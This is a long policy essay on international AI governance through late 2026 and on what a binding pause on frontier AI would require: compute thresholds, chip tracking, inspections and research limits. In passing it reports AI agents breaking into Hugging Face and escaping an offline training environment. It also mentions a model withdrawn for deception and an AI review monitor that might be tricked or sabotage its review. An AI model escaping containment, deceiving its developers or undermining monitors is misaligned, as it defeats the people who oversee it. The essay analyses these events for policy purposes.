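The Bletchley signatories promised to study the risks together and to meet again, which gave outsiders almost nothing to check. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. By November 2024 nine countries and the EU, but not China, had formed a network of such bodies. The institutes mostly test models with the developer's permission and cannot stop a release.

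At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments nearly matched the companies' promise to define intolerable risks. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would develop proposals by the next summit on when a model's risks become severe. China attended but did not sign.

The Paris summit of February 2025 largely left the thresholds off its agenda. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain and the United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on access and economic benefits.

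These years produced one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it. Members must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But the treaty exempts national security, gives members some choice in how they deal with private companies, provides for no fines, and would not stop a dangerous training run.

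### What Chinese and Western scientists agreed on

Scientists from China and the West have gone further than their governments. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023.

In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, take steps to gain undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Nor should any system be able to consistently mislead its makers about whether it could cross the other four lines.

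These are much more specific than anything in the 2025 red lines call. OpenAI's agents came close to crossing the one on cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face, but they did little economic damage.

Later meetings dealt with how to enforce such limits. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to pay for research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton joined them in calling for red lines that outsiders could verify.

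The participants' agreement makes it hard to argue that loss of control is only a Western worry. But it doesn't show what the average AI researcher in either country thinks, because most of the participants already took the danger seriously.

### The United Nations in September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 reached heads of government within days. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, the authorities would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that the warnings from the heads of the big American AI companies led him to contact colleagues abroad about a political response.

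Five days after that interview appeared, Norway and Finland led a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on September 21. Its signatories mention the summer's security incidents and the warnings of "leading scientists and executives". They ask companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds.

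This was the most ambitious request that a large group of governments had made, but its most important wording is weak. The signatories asked the companies for mandatory testing, but testing is mandatory only if somebody has the power to require it. The word "explore" does not commit anyone to build the institution. Leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed at first. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day.

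On September 23 the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Sam Altman that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists what each speaker wanted:

- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments and common tests for loss of control.
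- Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and a fast system for reporting incidents. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share the full records of what their agents did. He also warned against letting fear drive decisions.
- Bengio, who also spoke, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and for agreements that promote AI that is safe by design.

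Amodei's first proposal is probably the easiest to agree on and the least likely to change anything by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, whatever tools people use to make them, but it has no inspectorate. Altman's standard was stricter, but three days earlier one of OpenAI's own agents had found a way out of its offline training environment.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a technological clique and forcing other countries to take sides. The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

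Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's speeches but wanted rules that did not depend on the Council. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) said every country should license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and shut companies out of its market if they fail basic safety requirements. A country with no frontier developer can't halt much research, but it can close its market, and that threat is stronger the more customers it has.

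### Washington and Beijing

China's foreign ministry sharply criticized the American calls for a slowdown. TechRadar's feature on *Pacing the Frontier* reported in mid-September that Beijing regarded them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

The complaint had some basis. Amodei proposed coordination with authoritarian governments in the same essay in which he called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. A Chinese official could easily read the proposal as a plan to slow down while America was ahead.

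Beijing still acknowledged the danger. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

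On November 3, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. A general AI law has been on the government's agenda since 2023, so the announcement is weaker evidence than a published draft would be.

In September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but only if the other side answers. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

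Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but didn't describe any. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

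Two years earlier, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Nobody could verify that agreement either, but each government could at least cite the other's account. The agreement Bessent described covers much more than nuclear weapons, which may be why neither side wrote it down.

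### The Paris Call

On November 9 Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that governments and companies signed together. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The list that the Dutch government published the next day included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

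Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the declaration, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French Center for AI Safety complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains some fairly concrete commitments. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. That covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped, which most laws on released products do not cover. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

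Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that admits no independent evaluators could claim to comply. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

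The signatories also recognize the importance of reporting lines "that protect internal researchers". OpenAI signed one month after announcing that it had fired three safety researchers.

The French and Dutch texts list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text omits it from an otherwise identical list. The Canadian text may be an earlier draft, and including the word would not have created any inspectors.

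In a video message on November 23, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed, and suggested enforcing the principles by making their acceptance a condition for access to markets. If the EU adopted that condition, Google and Meta could no longer ignore the declaration without giving up European customers. But a court would need clearer wording than "where appropriate" to decide whether a company had broken the principles.

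### Guterres's request for a framework within a year

Macron was addressing a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, co-hosted by the UN and the Barbadian government. There, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation of advanced models.

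Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told reporters that the framework is "not a treaty" and "not regulation," according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. The summit's organizers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI out of the discussions.

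Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the one-year goal. The 2025 red lines call set a deadline in the same month, which governments have not yet met.

For many of the countries in Bridgetown, the main problem was their lack of control over technology they buy from abroad. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted small states to be able to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency as "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A buyer can write this into a contract without waiting for the United States or China to act, though it would not stop an agent that attacked from outside the country.

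### Why states have been slower than scientists

| Text | Who signed | Who was missing | Most specific promise or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Neither the US nor China | Study the risks together |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Propose common thresholds for severe risk |
| Norway and Finland's call, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission, later 32 states | US and China | Explore an institution that can verify compliance |
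| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies, later 18 leaders and 11 companies | US, China, Google and Meta | Build shutdown mechanisms |

Governments seem to react to specific wording much as petition signatories do. The vaguest text in the table is the only one that both the United States and China signed. Wording isn't the whole explanation, since the Paris statement of 2025 was also vague and the United States, where Trump had by then replaced Biden, refused to sign it.

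Scientists who endorse a red line usually give up nothing, but a government that accepts one may lose growth, military strength or its lead over a rival. It also has to trust the rival to keep to the agreement. Trump told reporters in September that America was ahead of China in AI and that "I want to keep it that way". John Strand, who owns an American security firm, told TechRadar that with incentives like these on both sides, calls for a slowdown "don't have much bite".

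AI's military value makes the distrust worse. In May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified networks. Analysts at Fudan University argued that this moves frontier work where outsiders cannot see it. In Europe, the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also combines defense with AI security and international governance.

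States have been slow to restrict technology that armies want, such as autonomous weapons. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty on these weapons by 2026. In November 2026 he was still asking governments to start negotiating one, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Computing power is also very unequally distributed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A freeze on new data centers would lock in that gap, so China would have good reason to refuse it. The Americans would have good reason to refuse a cap on the size of training runs, since it would hold them back first. Poorer countries are even further behind. Gill said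 that high-income countries have 500 teams to respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Many of these governments want more AI and more chips, and they may see a pause as one more way of keeping them out.

The last obstacle is inspection, because training runs are easy to hide. Fudan's analysts also point out that several generations of AI would appear while diplomats negotiated. That would be a serious problem for a treaty that named particular models, but less of a problem for one that regulated computing power or testing procedures.

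Kratsios rejected new global governance altogether, rather than saying that the United States would accept limits if it could verify China's compliance. Better inspection methods would not answer that objection, so inspection is probably not what is holding up an agreement now. Such methods would matter more to a government that already wanted a deal.

### What the alarm has changed

Supporters of the warnings can reasonably reply that agreements come last, after states have started talking about the subject. By Gill's count, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Much of that increase must come from the spread of AI, because hardly anyone in 2017 had used a chatbot capable enough to cause concern. Støre's account is more direct evidence that the warnings got states talking. He gave the company leaders' warnings as his reason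 for contacting other governments, and within a week he and his Finnish colleagues had a text that cited those warnings.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, gave a similar reason at the Security Council. He said the technology leaders were saying that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and "we cannot ignore them because they are right". The security incidents also mattered, and the Norwegian and Finnish text mentions them first. Without a break-in to cite, the same executives might have been received much less favourably, as they were in June.

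The effect of the warnings on the United States and China is harder to judge. Trump called the danger a hoax in September but was talking about joint guardrails with Xi two months later, and *Qiushi* printed a warning much like Bengio's. Either government may be preparing for real negotiations, or may only want to look responsible while it races to develop AI.

Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a single set of global safety standards. The United States and China are both members, which gives the British a better starting point than the Paris Call had. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country can block the standards.

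## What a binding pause would have to specify

A government that wanted a binding pause would have to write rules that an inspector could check. The rules would have to specify which activity stops and above what size, what starts and ends the pause, who checks compliance, and what happens to anyone who carries on. Two people who call for a pause can disagree on every one of these points.

### What stops, and for how long

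A ban on large training runs stops companies from building bigger models, but their researchers can keep looking for ways to get more out of the same computing power. A ban on capabilities research covers that work too, but is much harder to enforce. A ban on automated research stops AI systems from doing the work but lets people continue it. If governments ban only the release of new models, a company can still build a dangerous one and run it internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

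*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares plans that would stop different things. Its "Chip Production Moratorium" would stop factories everywhere from making advanced AI chips, but the basic version would not limit the use of existing chips. *A Narrow Path*, an earlier plan from other researchers, would require licenses above certain amounts of computation, ban AI that improves itself, and rule out superintelligence for two decades.

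A binding pause would also have to specify what triggers it. Another plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that governments act only after AI has done substantial harm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for acting earlier. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train. These are good reasons not to wait for a disaster, but governments would then have to accept the drawbacks of a pause before anyone could show them the danger.

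In November 2025, Scher's group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a paper that is mostly a draft treaty. The treaty has little in common with the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

| Choice | Pause letter, March 2023 | Draft agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training | Training, and research that advances general-purpose AI |
| Threshold | "More powerful than GPT-4" | 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4 |
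| Start | Immediately | When the agreement enters into force |
| Length | At least six months | Possibly decades |
| Who ends it | Not stated | The United States and China together |
| Who checks | Not stated | An international body and both countries' intelligence services |
| Violators | A government moratorium if labs refuse | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |

### The draft agreement, step by step

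The draft puts the United States and China in charge. They form a council that decides by consensus and can admit other members. A technical body does the daily work. In an emergency, its director can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Two governments would decide what the rest of the world may train. Other countries could be invited to join debates, but only council members could amend the treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that the two countries would dominate any AI agreement anyway, and that a small council can react quickly. They answer the broader worry about authoritarian abuse by arguing that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This assumes somebody could control it, which they treat as unlikely in the rest of their paper. The argument would also do little to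 reassure a country that fears domination by the United States and China with or without an agreement.

The treaty then sets three limits on training:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Any run above 10^22 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer has to show them the code and data, and may use only techniques from an approved list.

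Smaller training runs would need no permission, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the treaty treats any unauthorized training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and a prosecutor would only have to prove the size of the run.

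The next step is to gather the chips. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Within 120 days, each country must move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities and register it. Large data centers can stay in place under their present owners. Countries must update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors track new chips from the factory onward.

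The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The restrictions cover research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites. Applied work, such as AI for medical diagnosis, can continue.

If one country accuses another of cheating, the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council can then order an inspection, and inspectors must be given access within 24 hours. If a violation continues, members can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data center. They can do the same to countries that never joined. Members promise not to retaliate against such attacks, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise.

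A more basic weakness of the inspection clause is that the council has to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected country no right of refusal, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), though no member has ever requested such an inspection. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries rely on their own spies and satellites.

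### How a computing threshold works

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. The estimated total is the number of chips, times each chip's top speed in operations per second, times the share of that speed the chips reach in practice (the utilization), times the length of the training run in seconds.

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at the low precision that suits AI training. At 50% utilization, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, after about 7.3 days. They would need two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations, which is why the draft allows 16 unmonitored chips.

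The same formula gives the times for larger clusters. The last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think such a cluster would be to find.

| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Not required |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

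Large clusters usually lose some efficiency, so the real times would be somewhat longer. But a large data center could still exceed the limit in an afternoon, which is why the draft proposes keeping inspectors there continuously.

A fixed limit also gets weaker every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take a third as many next year, and 16 chips could train it in eight months instead of two years. After three years, the same chips would need 27 days. After a little more than four, training would take fewer than 10^22 operations and need no permission.

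Regulators could lower the limits to keep up, but then they would have to find smaller clusters. The 16-chip allowance would shrink to about five chips after one year and two after the second. Eventually regulators would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it worked. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computation to about a seventh.

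This erosion is the best argument for restricting research as well as training. The yearly figure comes from a period when anyone could do such research. A ban should therefore slow the erosion, but nobody knows by how much.

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposed agreements and divides enforcement into three jobs. Inspectors have to prevent prohibited uses of registered chips, make sure new chips get registered, and find hidden chips.

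The first two jobs look feasible. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a registered data center. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips.

A pause would be most vulnerable to hidden chips. Using public sources and searching only for large sites, Epoch AI has located the data centers that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the company that owns them, but hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Satellites can reliably detect a data center that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size could reach the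 draft's ceiling in little more than a day.

Critics can object that a treaty would stop honest developers while secret projects carried on. Scher and colleagues reply that a government has many ways to find chips in its own country, including sales records, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centers. But if the government itself is hiding the chips, other countries have to rely on spies and whistleblowers. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

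Nobody could rule out a secret cluster of 100 chips, but it would need more than six years to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training probably took. A treaty could still work at first despite some small hidden clusters, though each improvement in algorithms would make a cluster of the same size more dangerous.

Some tools for checking declared chips already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centers as usable now, although they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections as relatively established and also suggests a new method, in which owners would be ordered at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips.

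Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables would let a data center serve customers but not train large models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as evidence for later checks, though this doesn't help with undeclared chips.

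Chips with built-in controls that enforce the rules are still only a proposal. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave such controls their lowest rating, for technology without a working prototype. Scher and colleagues expected robust versions to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay switched off.

### Checking what researchers do

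Limits on research are harder to verify because many experiments are small. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than 8 H100 chips provide. The draft lets anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring, so a team could do a good deal of forbidden research without breaking the chip rules.

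Such a team would still face obstacles. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster. If all big clusters are registered, inspectors can check the training code there for methods that nobody has published or declared. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative.

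Scher lists 28 possible tools. Whistleblowing channels, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be straightforward to set up and are the best way to find secret projects. At known companies, the most promising tool is an AI system that reads all the code and alerts a human only when it finds something suspicious. This tool still needs development, because a developer might trick it, or it might be misaligned and sabotage the review.

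Automated research would make secret projects much harder to detect. A project that depends on human experts has employees who might report it, but once AI systems can do the research, a project needs little more than chips.

The list also includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Automated checks that reveal only violations would reduce that danger, and monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people. Scher and colleagues add that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. But nuclear weapons require rare materials, while some AI research requires only a few chips and a good idea. To enforce the ban seriously, a government would have to monitor far more ordinary activity, and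 the monitoring would become more intrusive as the research came to need smaller computers.

### When the pause ends

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its limits once researchers have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. These are sensible conditions, but the treaty text includes no test for whether they have been met. The council would decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

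The policy writer Anton Leicht objects to pauses in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), arguing that halting progress and resuming it later from a worse position looks like a "blunder". The position could worsen if chips and ideas accumulate during the pause. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If governments banned only large training runs for that long, and algorithms kept improving threefold each year, developers could restart with about 90 times the effective computing power. They might then make several years of progress in a few months, with every company rushing to be first.

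That figure is probably too high, since researchers would make slower progress without large experiments. The draft also restricts algorithm and chip research. It allows the council to cap chip production but doesn't require it to, and the cap is meant to stop a country from abandoning the treaty and racing ahead. A data center that served customers throughout the pause could switch to training on the day it ended. Governments could make the restart more gradual by raising the ceiling in steps, and the draft's technical body already has the power to adjust it, subject to a veto. A moratorium on chip production would address the accumulation of chips directly, but people would lose all the useful things they could have done with those chips.

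### A speed limit instead

A speed limit on automated research would not require a restart, because development would never stop. Dario Amodei has proposed legislation under which a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait, and the company's researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

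That exception makes the limit much weaker than it sounds. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the rule would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, because the previous model is only slightly worse. They estimate that Anthropic's own 14-day version would postpone it by 37 days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The two estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. But both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

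Limiting how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable might gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap of 15% of each company's computing power. In their illustration, a company without a cap uses 64%, and a capped company could use the difference to serve customers or do safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

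Both rules depend on knowing what a company does with its chips, since it could otherwise run the forbidden work on an unmonitored cluster. Dean and Larsen would require each company to log every job's model, user and chip-hours, and let an independent auditor check the log. They admit that determined cheating would defeat their basic method, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company at the 15% cap could secretly do 40% more capabilities research than the rule allows.

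Auditing a few known companies is far easier than finding every cluster of 17 chips in the world, but an American limit on the pace of AI development would not bind developers in China.

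## Where researchers stand on a moratorium, and why

Researchers who agree that a pause would be hard to enforce still disagree about whether governments should attempt one. Some want development to stop immediately, a few would change nothing, and most of the best-known researchers are somewhere in between. Signing a public statement doesn't reliably show what a researcher believes. For example, Geoffrey Hinton signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and a year later he told an interviewer that AI development was not going to stop.

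### An immediate and indefinite halt

David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium. "We just don't know how to build it safely. End of story," he said in August in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026). He regards the summer's break-ins as the natural result of building systems that people can barely understand or control. When Dario Amodei proposed pacing in September, Krueger replied that slowing down would not be enough (Vennavally-Rao, *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, 2026).

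Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took this position before almost anyone else. He refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought its proposal was too weak, and called in *TIME* for a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He and Nate Soares made the full case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers cannot choose exactly what goals a trained system will pursue, and that a system far more capable than people would pursue its goals effectively. In their view, human survival would probably not be among those goals, and people would have no chance to try again if such a system escaped control.

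Most engineering becomes safer by learning from accidents, so a lot depends on that last step. Critics can reply that people can already learn from AI accidents, such as the one at Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from systems people can still switch off may not apply to a system they can't.

The campaign group PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, calls for a treaty to stop training the most powerful systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Such a pause would be "indefinite" because it has no set end date, but it could end once those conditions are met.

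At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks similarly called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. Hendrycks said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years, and "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". His pause would exempt specialized systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and would spend the time making them more reliable and secure.

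The demand has also spread beyond AI researchers. In September 2026, more than 60 civil society organizations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told the DealBook panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That worry is fair for a ban on small experiments but exaggerated for a limit on the biggest runs, which only a few large data centers can carry out. In October, Krueger and colleagues proposed that factories stop making chips that can train AI, and that countries replace the existing ones with chips that can only run finished models. Inspectors would then have less reason to watch researchers. But countries would first have to find and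 replace millions of chips, and the owners would want to keep them.

### A ban on superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants to forbid AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to encourage the rest. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that this combination poses the greatest danger. AlphaFold is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but can do only one job. Developers could keep building systems like these, and society would keep most of the benefits.

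Yoshua Bengio supported both conditions of the 2025 call. He said that scientists must first work out how to design AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming people, and that the public should have a much stronger say in the decision.

One objection to banning superintelligence while allowing useful tools is that nobody knows where one begins and the other ends. Each model is somewhat better than the last, so a developer can always say that the next one will still be a tool. Aguirre proposes capping the computing power used to train and run a system, so that regulators don't have to judge its intelligence. This makes the ban enforceable, but it also removes most of the difference between his position and Hendrycks's, since both would stop the largest training runs and leave specialized AI alone.

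### A pause once there is evidence of danger

Other researchers would prefer to agree now on what evidence would justify stopping. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, defended this approach in October 2023. He thought a long, well-enforced global pause, including limits on making some chips, could reduce the risk significantly. But it would have significant drawbacks, and he saw little chance of it without clearer evidence. Meanwhile, he supported threshold policies like the one Anthropic had just published. People who think dangerous AI is far away give up little by accepting such a policy because they don't expect to reach the threshold.

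However, the evidence may come too late. Geoffrey Irving, a longtime AI safety researcher, makes this objection in the title of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). If he is right, a pause that depends on proof will not start in time. He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

Christiano's side can cite at least one recent case in which testing stopped a release. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Stuart Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. But OpenAI had already trained the model, and OpenAI decided what the results meant. A company that sets its own conditions for pausing can also change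 them, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its 2023 promise.

### Slowing down, or preparing to

Neel Nanda and Jason Wolfe, who both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, argued in their comments for building the means to slow down, whether or not anyone ever used them. This position is attractive because people can share it without agreeing about the danger.

Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI have since gone further. Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He added that American competitive pressure could never justify recklessness. Nolan reported that Pachocki supports both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies.

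Krueger thinks this is too little. Others fear that governments would misuse the power to slow AI development, or never lift the restrictions. Time is a more practical problem. Hinton thinks only one or two years may be left to prepare, and robust controls built into chips could take longer than that. A government that wants the option to slow development may have to start with cruder tools, such as inspectors in known data centers.

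### Approval before release

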